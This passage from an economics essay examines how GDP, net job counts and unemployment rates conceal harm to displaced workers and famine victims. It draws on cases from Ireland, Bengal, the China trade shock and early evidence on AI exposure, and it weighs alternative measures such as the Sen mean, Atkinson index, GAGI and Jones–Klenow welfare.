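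Smoothing can hide even a fall this large. On the official figures, output was about 38 percent higher in 1965 than in 1957, so a line between those two years shows steady growth of about 4 percent a year. Choosing those years hides the famine without falsifying any data.

### Ireland without the missing people

Ireland is a poor example of starvation amid plenty, because about 3 million people there depended mainly on potatoes, and a plant disease destroyed much of the crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. About a million people died, and roughly another million had emigrated by 1851. But Ireland belonged to the United Kingdom, which was rich enough to buy food for the hungry. The government spent about £10 million on relief, half of what it had paid slave owners a decade earlier.

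Gaps in the records were enough to hide the Irish famine from later growth charts, without any official falsification. Nobody compiled yearly GDP, and the state did not register all Irish deaths until 1864, so historians have had to estimate the losses largely from the censuses of 1841 and 1851. Maddison's estimates of Irish output per head are for 1820 and 1870, so a line drawn between them does not show the famine.

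Population change affects output per head much more in Ireland than in the Soviet Union. In Maddison's figures, Irish output per head roughly doubled over those fifty years, but total output rose by only about half, because the population fell from about 7.1 million to 5.4 million. Measured in log points, the fall in population accounts for nearly two-fifths of the growth in output per head.

Some of that two-fifths of the improvement reflected real gains. Many of the missing people had emigrated, and some were better off abroad. With fewer people looking for work and land, wages also rose, so many survivors became richer. In the village at the start of this section, by contrast, the average rose without anyone gaining. Output per head cannot separate these effects. In Ireland, the people who died were disproportionately labourers and smallholders with very low incomes.

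### Which signs came first

In Bengal, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy gave a much earlier warning than the death rate. In Birbhum, that amount had fallen by more than 60 percent by November 1942, thirteen months before deaths peaked across the province. District officers reported hunger marches in December, people going without food in February and rice looting in March. On 27 April, one report warned of a "major economic catastrophe".

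Poor people then began to leave the countryside. By May they were queuing for hours outside Calcutta's food shops, and by July they filled the city's streets. Families sold their land to buy food, and there were 1.7 million land transfers in 1943. The burials came later, with relief organisations in Calcutta disposing of 3,363 bodies in October alone.

None of these signs was conclusive on its own. Food prices were rising across wartime India, and people migrate for many reasons. By February the wage in Birbhum, measured in rice, had recovered to three-quarters of its old value, which might have reassured an official watching only that figure. Birbhum was also in western Bengal, most of which escaped the worst of the famine. Together, though, the falling real wage, the hunger marches and the district reports were strong evidence months before people began dying in large numbers. Modern famine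 warning systems combine signs of this kind.

Bengal's government had rules for famine relief but never officially declared a famine. The governor explained that it did not have enough food for the rations the rules required. When a minister announced in February 1943 that Bengal would harvest 6.9 million tons of rice but needed 9.3 million, the price rose sharply. H. S. Suhrawardy, who took charge of food supplies that spring, therefore insisted that there was enough food, but prices kept rising. He later said he had wanted to prevent panic and hoarding.

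Sen argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press, public meetings and the fear of losing elections force governments to act. Ó Gráda cites later research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that disaster relief was more generous in Indian states where more people read newspapers and governments were more accountable to voters.

The Bengal famine partly supports this claim. Wartime censors concealed the full scale of the 1942 cyclone until January 1943, and the authorities shut down some nationalist newspapers. But the press was free enough to report the famine earlier than it did. *The Statesman*, Calcutta's most influential English-language paper, repeated the official line for months before it published photographs of the starving in August 1943.

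Ireland is a harder case for Sen. Newspapers reported the hunger from the beginning, and Irish members sat in Parliament in London throughout the famine, though hardly any of the people who starved could vote.

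## How job totals hide what happens to displaced workers, before AI and since

The monthly change in jobs that makes the news is a small difference between two large numbers. In July 2026, American employers hired 5.054 million people, and 5.072 million people left or lost a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The number of jobs therefore fell by about 18,000, or roughly one in every 9,000.

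### Gross and net flows

Economists call the two large numbers gross flows and the difference between them the net flow. With E for employment, H for hires and S for separations, the change over a month is

E₁ − E₀ = H − S.

A chart of total employment shows the same net fall of 18,000 whether 18,000 people lost their jobs and nobody else left or started one, or more than five million people left jobs and almost as many started them.

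Large gross flows don't by themselves indicate harm. Of July's separations, 3.1 million were quits, and many people quit for a better job. Another 350,000 were mostly retirements, transfers and deaths. Layoffs and discharges came to 1.7 million, or about 20 million a year at that rate, but they include seasonal workers whose season ended and people fired for misconduct. Displacement, where an employer no longer wants that person to do the work, is only part of the 1.7 million, and the survey does not count it separately.

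A second official series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics*, counts jobs instead of people. It totals the jobs added at private workplaces that opened or expanded and, separately, the jobs lost at those that closed or shrank. In the first quarter of 2026, gains were 7.381 million and losses were 7.293 million, a net gain of 88,000. Even these gross figures net out changes within each workplace. If an insurer dismisses ten claims clerks and hires ten programmers at the same office, the series records neither a gain nor a loss.

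Subtracting job losses from job gains hides little when the people who lose jobs also get the new ones, as when a cook loses one job and starts another at similar pay the next week. The net figure misleads when the new jobs go to other people, are in other places, or pay much less.

### How unemployment can fall when nobody finds work

The unemployment rate has a similar weakness. American statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have looked for it in the past four weeks, with an exception for those who expect their employer to recall them. The rate is

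u = U/(E + U),

where U is the number of unemployed people and E the number in work. Anyone who gives up looking drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. In October 2026, 7.07 million Americans were unemployed in a labour force of 170.68 million, a rate of 4.14 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If 250,000 of them had stopped looking, the rate would have been 4.00 percent, with no more people in work than before. The employment-population ratio, which divides the number in work by the whole adult population, would have stayed at 59.3 percent.

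People stop looking all the time. These are the movements between September and October, in millions, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026):

| Status in September | Employed in October | Unemployed in October | Outside the labour force in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 156.68 | 1.56 | 4.87 |
| Unemployed | 1.87 | 3.68 | 1.56 |
| Outside the labour force | 5.03 | 1.81 | 98.23 |

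Unemployment fell by only 41,000 that month, but about 3.4 million people left unemployment. About 45 percent of them had stopped looking or become unavailable for work. Among people who left employment, three times as many went straight out of the labour force as became unemployed. Many of them were retiring, studying or looking after children, so the 4.87 million is not a count of hidden job losses. But a man of 58 who loses his job and decides that nobody will hire him is counted in the same category as someone who retired by choice.

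About 6.0 million people outside the labour force in October said they wanted a job. Counting them all as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to 7.4 percent, but that measure is too broad for most purposes because it includes people who could not have started work. The official rate is too narrow in another way, because it counts anyone who did paid work in the survey week as employed, including an accountant who lost a full-time post and worked five hours in a shop.

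### What a lost job costs

Researchers have to follow the same people for years to find out what happens to displaced workers. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan did this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), using administrative records from Pennsylvania, where the steel industry and other manufacturers shed many workers in the early 1980s. They took a 5 percent sample of the state's workers and focused on those with at least six years at the same firm. They looked at people who left firms that were cutting a large part of their workforce, to avoid confusing displacement with dismissal for poor work.

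In simplified form, their equation for the earnings of worker i in quarter t is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + eᵢₜ.

αᵢ is the worker's usual level of earnings, γₜ is whatever affected everyone's pay in that quarter, and e is the unexplained remainder. Dᵏ equals 1 if the worker lost the job k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise; k is negative for quarters before the loss. Each δₖ therefore measures the gap between what displaced workers earned and what they would have earned if their earnings had moved in line with those of workers who stayed.

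The long-term losses averaged 25 percent a year. They varied little with age and sex, and were large even for people who found new jobs at similar firms. Earnings began to fall before workers left, as struggling firms cut hours and overtime, so using only the last year at the firm as the baseline understates the loss. If a worker's pay falls from 100 to 90 in that last year and to 75 afterwards, the measured loss is 17 percent instead of 25.

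Jacobson and colleagues also left out people with no earnings in the state for a whole year, because they could not tell whether those people had retired, moved away or failed to find work. Their estimate is therefore probably too low for the worst-hit workers. The choice of Pennsylvania, however, raises the estimate. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek repeated the analysis with Connecticut data in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* and found initial losses of more than 30 percent, which shrank to 15 percent or less after six years. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who claimed unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had an unusually large share of them. A lasting loss of about 15 percent is thus a better guide to what follows an ordinary layoff, while 25 percent is a better guide to what follows the collapse of a region's main industry.

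Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) extended the method to the whole country, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It covered men under 50 with at least three years in the job, according to an NBER summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*. Davis and von Wachter added up each man's losses over the twenty years after a mass layoff, discounting later years at 5 percent because money received later is worth less. Men displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those displaced when it was above 8 percent.

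At that discount rate, a payment of 1 a year for twenty years has a present value of about 12.5, so the two losses are equivalent to pay cuts of about 11 percent and 22 percent in each of the twenty years. Davis and von Wachter found that a leading theoretical model of unemployment produced losses only a quarter as large. Economists who relied on that model would have greatly underestimated the harm of job loss. Such large and uneven losses are also why Krebs's estimates of the cost of recessions were so much higher than Lucas's.

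### Deaths after displacement

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania earnings records of male workers to national death records from 1980 to 2006. For men who had been with their employer for years, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later their death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, men displaced at 40 would live 1.0 to 1.5 years less.

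Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether firms had laid off their sickest workers first, and concluded that this did not account for the rise in mortality. Men who lost more earnings also had larger increases in mortality, which is consistent with lost income doing some of the harm. The estimates may be too high for younger workers or for countries with public health care, because they come from long-serving men in one industrial state, many of whom lost their health insurance with their jobs.

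These results are compatible with the evidence that American death rates fell during the Depression. Suppose 2 percent of men lose a long-held job and their death rate rises by 75 percent. That adds 1.5 percent to deaths among all men. If everyone else's death rate falls by 2 percent in the same year, perhaps because there is less traffic, total deaths fall and the extra deaths among the displaced don't show in the total.

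Job loss also hurts workers' families. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* reports that displaced workers with chronic illnesses see doctors less often and spend less on medicines, and that their children are more likely to repeat a school year. In a Canadian study, children who were between 11 and 14 when their fathers lost a job earned 9 percent less as young adults than their peers.

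### What Chinese imports did to places and to people

Imports from China grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s, and they provide the best modern evidence on what happens when a whole trade declines in a growing economy. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to Chinese competition as

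exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ/Lᵢ) × (ΔMⱼ/Lⱼ).

Lᵢⱼ/Lᵢ is the share of zone i's workers who are in industry j, ΔMⱼ is the growth in imports of that industry's products from China, and Lⱼ is the number of workers in that industry nationwide. For example, if a tenth of a zone's workers make furniture, and furniture imports from China grow by $10,000 per American furniture worker, the zone's exposure is $1,000 per worker.

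American imports might also rise for domestic reasons, such as a change in what shoppers want. To isolate the effect of the country's growing capacity, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States. They found that each extra $1,000 of exposure over a decade lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points, or 600 jobs in a zone with 100,000 people of working age. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. Displaced workers mostly stayed where they were, although textbook models had assumed they would move away. In exposed zones, unemployment rose, more people left the labour force, and wages outside manufacturing fell.

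The growth of Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, which allowed researchers to look for a recovery. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson, Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler used records that link individual workers to their employers from 2000 to 2019. They found that total employment in the places exposed to these imports more than recovered after 2010. A chart of local jobs would show a bad decade followed by a return to growth.

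But the people in the new jobs were mostly not those who had lost the old ones. They included many young adults who had been below working age when the imports arrived, and immigrants in their first American jobs. Women, Hispanic Americans and graduates were overrepresented. The new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, often with low pay. Few former manufacturing workers moved into them. Most stayed where they were and many kept working, but they never fully made up their lost earnings. The local employment rate also remained lower than it would otherwise have been. The recovery took about a generation, as it may have done for the families of English hand spinners.

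### The dispute over the national total

Comparing zones shows how much worse exposed places did than others, but it cannot by itself show how many jobs the country lost. If a furniture town's decline frees workers and spending for a city elsewhere, the comparison counts the city's gain as part of the town's relative loss. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues tried to account for local spending and the links between industries, and estimated that the country lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

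Other economists reached very different totals. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu calculated that growth in American exports created almost as many jobs between 1991 and 2007 as Chinese imports destroyed. Their result is useful for describing trade as a whole, but American exports to Germany or Mexico might have grown anyway, so it is not clear that those jobs should be counted against the losses from Chinese imports. Zhi Wang, Shang-Jin Wei and colleagues made a stronger objection in 2018, which was that cheaper parts and materials from China helped American firms to expand. Counting those firms, they estimated that trade with China raised employment and real wages overall, mainly through jobs outside manufacturing.

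Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager (2019), in *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, estimated that trade with China also lowered American consumer prices, enough to give consumers about $400,000 for every job it displaced. Prices fell more for goods that poorer families buy. The estimate is about ten times what standard trade models would imply, and much of it comes from American producers cutting their profit margins, which is a loss to their owners. A worker earning $50,000 a year who suffered the larger of Davis and von Wachter's losses would lose $140,000. Even if the true gain were half of Jaravel and Sager's estimate, consumers could have compensated that worker in full and kept about $60,000.

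Those who gained from trade mostly did not compensate those who lost. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2021 that government transfers rose only modestly in areas exposed to import competition, and consisted largely of ordinary pensions and health care for the old. They also calculated that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of areas, even with a generous allowance for cheaper goods. Using a trade model, Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi estimated that the average American gained, while some groups of workers had losses up to five times as large as the average gain. The dispute about the national total therefore matters less than it seems to for the workers first hit, since no serious participant disputes that they lost.

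### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The best-known evidence that people are already losing work to AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do, with software development and customer service near the top, and tracked employment by age from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

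Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 but grew by 6 to 9 percent among older workers. If the younger group made up a tenth of workers in those occupations and older workers' employment grew by 7 percent, total employment would still have risen by almost 6 percent, and a chart by occupation would show only that growth.

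The first version of the study found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for whatever affected each firm as a whole. A November 2025 update put the relative decline at 16 percent. Employment could, for example, fall from 100 to 94 in the most exposed jobs and rise from 100 to 112 in the least exposed, and the relative decline would be 16 percent although only 6 percent of the exposed jobs had gone. The decline in the study was concentrated in work that AI tends to automate. Young workers' employment held up where people mostly used AI to assist them.

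Critics point out that the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and that technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Both would lead firms to stop recruiting junior programmers, whatever AI could do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answered that they had compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of higher borrowing costs if a company cuts everyone equally. They also found the pattern after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, but it does not address the possibility that a company responded to higher interest rates by cutting its graduate intake in the departments where it had hired too many people.

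Other evidence is mixed. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied the careers of about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and found that firms which adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff afterwards, compared with firms that did not. This was mainly because they hired fewer people, and dismissals changed little. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to recruit differently anyway. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, used the official household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.

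If AI harms workers by reducing hiring, layoff counts and studies of displaced workers will miss it, because they cover only people who had a job to lose. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer but works in a café instead still counts as employed. That graduate's loss is probably smaller than a laid-off steelworker's. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession at first earned about 9 percent less than those who graduated in better times, and that the gap closed within about ten years. A permanent fall in demand for beginners could hurt graduates for longer, but nobody has yet had time to observe one.

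### Why the broader measures show so little

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether Americans are changing occupations unusually fast. Its measure is a dissimilarity index,

D = ½ Σᵢ |sᵢₜ − sᵢ₀|,

where sᵢ₀ is occupation i's share of all workers at the start and sᵢₜ its share t months later. If 2 percent of workers move from clerical jobs to nursing and nothing else changes, one share falls by 2 points, another rises by 2, and D is 2 percent. In their first report, in October 2025, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that some of the change had begun earlier. They saw no discernible disruption.

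That is strong evidence against a sudden upheaval across the economy, but weak evidence about young workers, because the index compares the net share of workers in each occupation. It does not change when a company replaces a 23-year-old programmer with a 40-year-old one.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, journalism and software development. AI users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average, but their earnings and recorded hours had not changed measurably. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

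An average effect on earnings below 1 percent rules out mass displacement. If one worker in twenty had lost all their earnings and nobody had gained, average earnings would have fallen by 5 percent. But if only one in 200 had lost everything, the average would have fallen by half a percent, which the study could not have distinguished from zero. The records also end in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

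Newer American figures still show no mass displacement. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that employers laid off or discharged 1 percent of their workers in October 2026, a rate near historic lows. Vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the sectors that seem most vulnerable to AI. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

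Job totals can hide weaker hiring in some industries. Finance and insurance firms hired 92,000 people in July 2026, down from 151,000 a year earlier, and laid off fewer people than in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That combination keeps employment fairly steady but makes it harder for newcomers to get in. It fits what Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe, but it fits equally well with nervous employees staying put and leaving few posts to fill, and one preliminary monthly figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

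### The jobs report of 4 December 2026

The latest American jobs report shows how easily a headline can mislead in either direction. In November, payrolls fell by 6,000 and the unemployment rate fell too:

| Measure | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in payroll jobs | +144,000 | −6,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation rate | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Employment-population ratio | 59.3% | 59.3% |

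The first row comes from a survey of employers and the rest from a survey of households, so the two headline figures do not have to agree. Unemployment fell in this case mainly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The rounded totals imply that the number of unemployed people fell by between 160,000 and 220,000, while the number in work hardly changed. Gould makes the same point in *A weakening labor market*, writing that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons and that the employment-population ratio (59.3 percent in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report*, 2026) was unchanged.

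The labour force's fall of 178,000 in November reversed less than half of October's rise of 421,000, so it does not show that 178,000 people had given up hope. The household survey is too small to measure such movements well, and the bureau treats a monthly change in employment as statistically significant only if it exceeds about 650,000. For the payroll survey, the threshold is about 122,000. Economists had expected a gain of roughly 90,000 jobs, so even the gap between their forecast and the result was within the margin of error. The revisions deserve more attention. September's gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000, Brown (2026) notes in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, and average growth over three months was only 47,000.

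Slow job growth may now be normal. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, who attributes it to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. Keeping unemployment at 4 percent takes 96,000 new jobs a month if the labour force grows by 100,000 a month, and none if it does not grow. According to Rainey, the labour force shrank by a million over the past year, although the bureau updates its population estimates every January, which can distort year-to-year comparisons.

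Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wanted a job already had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said employers were doing little hiring or firing. The pay data support Long's view more than Weinberg's. Hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, while prices rose by about 3.7 percent. If employers had been competing hard for scarce workers, wages would probably have risen faster than prices.

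None of this is evidence of harm from AI. The largest losses were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality and 13,000 in transport and warehousing. Neither sector depends mainly on the office work that language models do best. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

The clearest bad news in the report is that average hourly pay for people who were still employed fell by about 0.7 percent after inflation. That drop doesn't show up in the payroll count or the unemployment rate.

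## Measures that would have shown the harm

Most of the harm described so far was recorded somewhere, whether in a parish's replies to a royal commission, a death register or the wage book of a Bengal dairy. Anyone watching only national output had little reason to look there. Economists have proposed many statistics to supplement GDP, but some would have shown the harm to spinners without showing the harm to slum children, and some would have been available years too late to help anybody.

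### Incomes in the middle and at the bottom

The simplest alternative to average income is the median, the income of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by income. American median household income grew by 1.7 percent a year after inflation between 2010 and 2024, while the income of the top 5 percent grew by 2.4 percent a year, according to official figures collected in *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026). Over those fourteen years, the median rose by 27 percent and the income of the top 5 percent rose by 39 percent.

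The median's main advantage is that it doesn't change when only the highest earners gain, but it also doesn't change when the lowest earners lose everything. If every hand spinner earned less than the median and then earned nothing, the median stayed the same. If statisticians counted only people with earnings, the median rose, because the spinners were no longer included.

Growth rates for each income group avoid this problem. Total growth is a weighted average of them,

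g = Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the growth of group i's income and sᵢ is its share of all income at the start. The weights are shares of income, so poor people count for little. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 12 percent of its income. If that half loses a tenth of its income and the richer half gains 4 percent, the total grows by 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 10 = 2.3 percent, which looks like a good year.

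The economists Saez and Zucman point out that no government had a standard, regularly updated statistic for inequality comparable to GDP. *Distributional National Accounts* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2018) provides one for the United States. It combines tax, survey and national accounts data to divide all national income since 1913 among the population, so that the groups' growth adds up to the official total.

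Tax data arrive late, however. In *Real-Time Inequality*, Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023) estimate each quarter's income distribution about a month after the first GDP figure for that quarter. They take the latest yearly distribution and scale each kind of income, such as wages, rents and profits, to its newest official total. Then they update the distribution of wages using monthly household surveys and payroll counts by industry and county, and add new government benefits according to eligibility rules. The wage update matters most in recessions, when some workers lose their jobs and others keep them. Researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis had tried scaling alone, which worked in normal years but badly understated inequality in recessions.

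Blanchet and colleagues tested their method on the years since 1976, and it got the direction of each group's income right 80 to 90 percent of the time. Incomes rise in most years, so always guessing "up" would also do fairly well. The estimates' accuracy during recessions is more impressive. The method assumes that the distribution of profits and other capital income, about 30 percent of total income, does not change in the short run. That is reasonable over a few months, but less so if a new technology quickly makes some owners rich.

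Measuring income by group has a deeper problem, because the groups are ranks in the income distribution and people move between them. If a weaver drops from the middle to the bottom tenth and a labourer's son rises to take his place, both groups have the same income as before, so only records that follow the same person over time can show the weaver's loss.

### Averages marked down for inequality

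Another approach is to keep a single figure but reduce it when incomes are unequal. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes the Sen mean, named after Amartya Sen:

S = μ(1 − G).

Here μ is mean income and G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. S is the lower of two randomly picked people's incomes, averaged over all possible picks, including those where the same person is picked twice.

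Take the invented workforce used earlier, in which 15 of every 100 workers are spinners earning 10 pence a day and the other 85 earn 30. The mean is 27 pence. The chance that both picks earn 30 is 0.85², or 0.7225, so

S = 0.7225 × 30 + 0.2775 × 10 = 24.45,

and G is 1 − 24.45/27, or about 0.09. Machines then take all the spinning, the spinners earn nothing, and everyone else's pay rises by 6 percent to 31.8 pence. The mean is still 27, and labour's share of income is back where it started. S has dropped by 6 percent, to 22.98.

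The Sen mean therefore shows a loss that both the average and labour's share miss. It no longer shows that loss once the other workers' pay has risen by about 13 percent in total, which takes about twelve years at 1 percent a year. S is then back at 24.45, although the spinners still earn nothing. If the statisticians leave people without earnings out of the count, S jumps by 30 percent on the day the spinners lose their work.

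The Atkinson index lets the user choose how much weight the poorest get. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* builds it from a general mean of incomes, which can be written

yₑ = [(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)),

where yᵢ is person i's income, n is the number of people and γ has the same role as in Lucas's formula. If everyone had an income of yₑ, the result would be as good as the actual, unequal distribution. The index is 1 − yₑ/μ, the fraction of average income that society could give up in exchange for equality.

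Suppose the displaced spinners get 2 pence a day from the parish. Average income then rises by 1 percent, while the Sen mean falls by 4 percent. With γ = 1, where yₑ becomes the geometric mean, yₑ falls by 17 percent, and with γ = 3 it falls by 75 percent. An official who wanted to report a smaller loss could therefore pick a lower γ. If γ is 1 or more, a single recorded income of zero also makes yₑ zero for the whole country, so statisticians must drop people with no income or adjust their recorded incomes, even though these are the people who matter most in a study of displacement.

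Inequality measures can disagree about which of two countries is more unequal. *Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* ranks the same distributions by four standard measures and correlates the rankings, with 1 meaning that two rankings match and about 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation between the Gini coefficient and the mean relative deviation was 0.909. It was 0.152 between the coefficient of variation, which reacts strongly to very high incomes, and the standard deviation of log income, which reacts strongly to very low ones.

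### GAGI and the double correction for inflation

Kandasamy, an independent researcher, designed the Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index (GAGI) as an alarm that regulators could use to monitor automation. It is close to a Sen mean of GDP per head:

GAGI = [(1 − G) × Y/P] ÷ [its value in 2010],

where Y is real GDP per head and P is the consumer price index. All the inputs are public, and anyone can check the sum.

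In all seven G7 countries, GAGI stayed below an index of GDP per head from 2010 to 2026. The gap widened after 2022 and was largest in the United States. Japan and Italy had nearly flat GAGI and little investment in AI, which Kandasamy interprets as stagnation without automation. Kandasamy calls the widening gap "temporally coincident" with the spread of generative AI but says the evidence does not show that AI caused it. Layoff figures support this caution, since American employers attributed 54,836 announced job cuts to AI in 2025, or about three for every 10,000 workers.

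A bigger difficulty is that the formula divides by P even though Y is already corrected for inflation. Kandasamy anticipates this objection and answers that the two corrections use different prices. Real GDP uses the prices of what a country produces, while P covers what households buy, including imported fuel and food. The two did diverge in the energy shock of 2021–23, and the difference matters to households. But the way to capture it is to divide GDP in current money by P alone, whereas GAGI divides by both sets of prices.

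If every price and every income in a country rises by 10 percent, nobody is better or worse off and real GDP per head is unchanged, but GAGI wrongly falls by 9 percent. With inequality constant, the index drops whenever consumer prices rise faster than real output per head, as they do in most ordinary years.

Kandasamy expected the price correction to matter much less than the inequality correction, but had not recalculated the index with only one correction applied. Judging by the figures in the paper, the price correction matters more. The American Gini coefficient rose from 40.0 to 41.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, which lowers GAGI by 3 percent. Consumer prices rose by 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers GAGI by 20 percent.

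The projections have the same flaw. In the business-as-usual scenario, GAGI falls to a danger level of 0.85 by the early 2030s. Rising inequality lowers the index by roughly 0.2 percent a year in that scenario, while inflation of 3 percent lowers it by 2.9 percent. Even the assumptions of the well-governed scenario, with real growth of 1.8 percent and inflation of 2.5 percent, make the index fall by 0.7 percent a year once inequality stops changing. The G7 results mostly reflect the inflation of the early 2020s. The underlying idea is still useful, and a version that corrects for prices only once would be easy to compute.

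### Years of life and hours of work

The index of English living standards described earlier adapts a method from Jones and Klenow's *Beyond GDP?* (2010). They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, with that country's chances of being poor, being overworked or dying before forty. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States as attractive as that one.

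Their results provide the best argument that GDP is good enough. The correlation between this measure and GDP per head was 0.98 across 13 countries, and the correlation between their growth rates was 0.97 across nine. Where the two differed, GDP often understated progress. In seven countries with data from the 1980s or early 1990s to the mid-2000s, income grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year, while welfare grew faster, at 3.1 percent, because people were living longer.

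GDP can safely show whether Malawi is poorer than France. Income per head in the sample varied by a factor of more than 70, so almost any error looks small by comparison. But the median gap between welfare and income was about 35 percent. In 2007, Russia had 37 percent of American income per head but only 21 percent of American welfare, mainly because Russians died so young. The growth comparison is better evidence for GDP, but it includes no famine, and its Russian data start in 1998, after the worst of the collapse.

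The method is also poorly suited to a transition. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, write that the index is "not good at capturing transition dynamics", because it treats one year's death rates and working hours as lasting a lifetime. It counts all time outside paid work as leisure or useful work at home. In their main version, the burden of working is 7.1 × (h/5,840)², where h is hours worked a year and 5,840 is the number of waking hours. For someone who works 2,000 hours, that is 0.83. Losing the job removes this burden, which in the formula makes up for a fall in consumption of as much as 56 percent, so a laid-off worker whose consumption halves is counted as slightly better off.

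That result is absurd for most people who lose a job, and it also distorts the record of the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1933, American consumer spending per head fell by 21 percent, or 23.6 log points, while life expectancy rose by 10.9 percent. If a year of life is worth more than 2.2 years of consumption, the index shows an improvement over the Depression. Jones and Klenow's American figures, scaled to 1933 incomes, imply a value slightly above 2.2, and including the leisure of the unemployed would raise the index further.

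### Asking people how their lives are going

Deaton's *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* reports that unemployment usually lowers people's wellbeing in surveys by more than the lost income can explain, which contradicts the idea that unemployment is a kind of holiday.

Angus Deaton used a Gallup poll that began in January 2008 and telephoned 1,000 American adults every day. It asked them to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. No other measure discussed here gave results so quickly. The average rating fell sharply in the autumn of 2008, and worry and stress rose. Unemployment more than doubled, to 10.6 percent by January 2010, and was still high at the end of that year, but by then the average rating had largely recovered.

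So ladder ratings reflected the panic but not the long aftermath, partly because they change little with income. Across countries, a person's rung rises by about 0.84 for each unit of the natural log of GDP per head, so a 5 percent fall in income should lower the average by only 0.04 of a rung. Minor flaws in the survey can easily hide a change that small. Asking about politics first lowered people's ratings of their lives by far more than the worst of the crisis had. The largest jump in the series, in April 2009, came from a change in the order of questions. For a real improvement of that size, GDP per head would have had to more than double.

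Sen also objected, and Deaton accepts, that people who are hungry and ill for years may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and report that they are content. Deaton found more sign of such adaptation in daily moods than in answers to the ladder question. The safest way to use these surveys to study displaced workers is to compare their answers with those of similar people who kept their jobs, because a national average dilutes their answers just as GDP dilutes their wages.

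### Direct signs of harm

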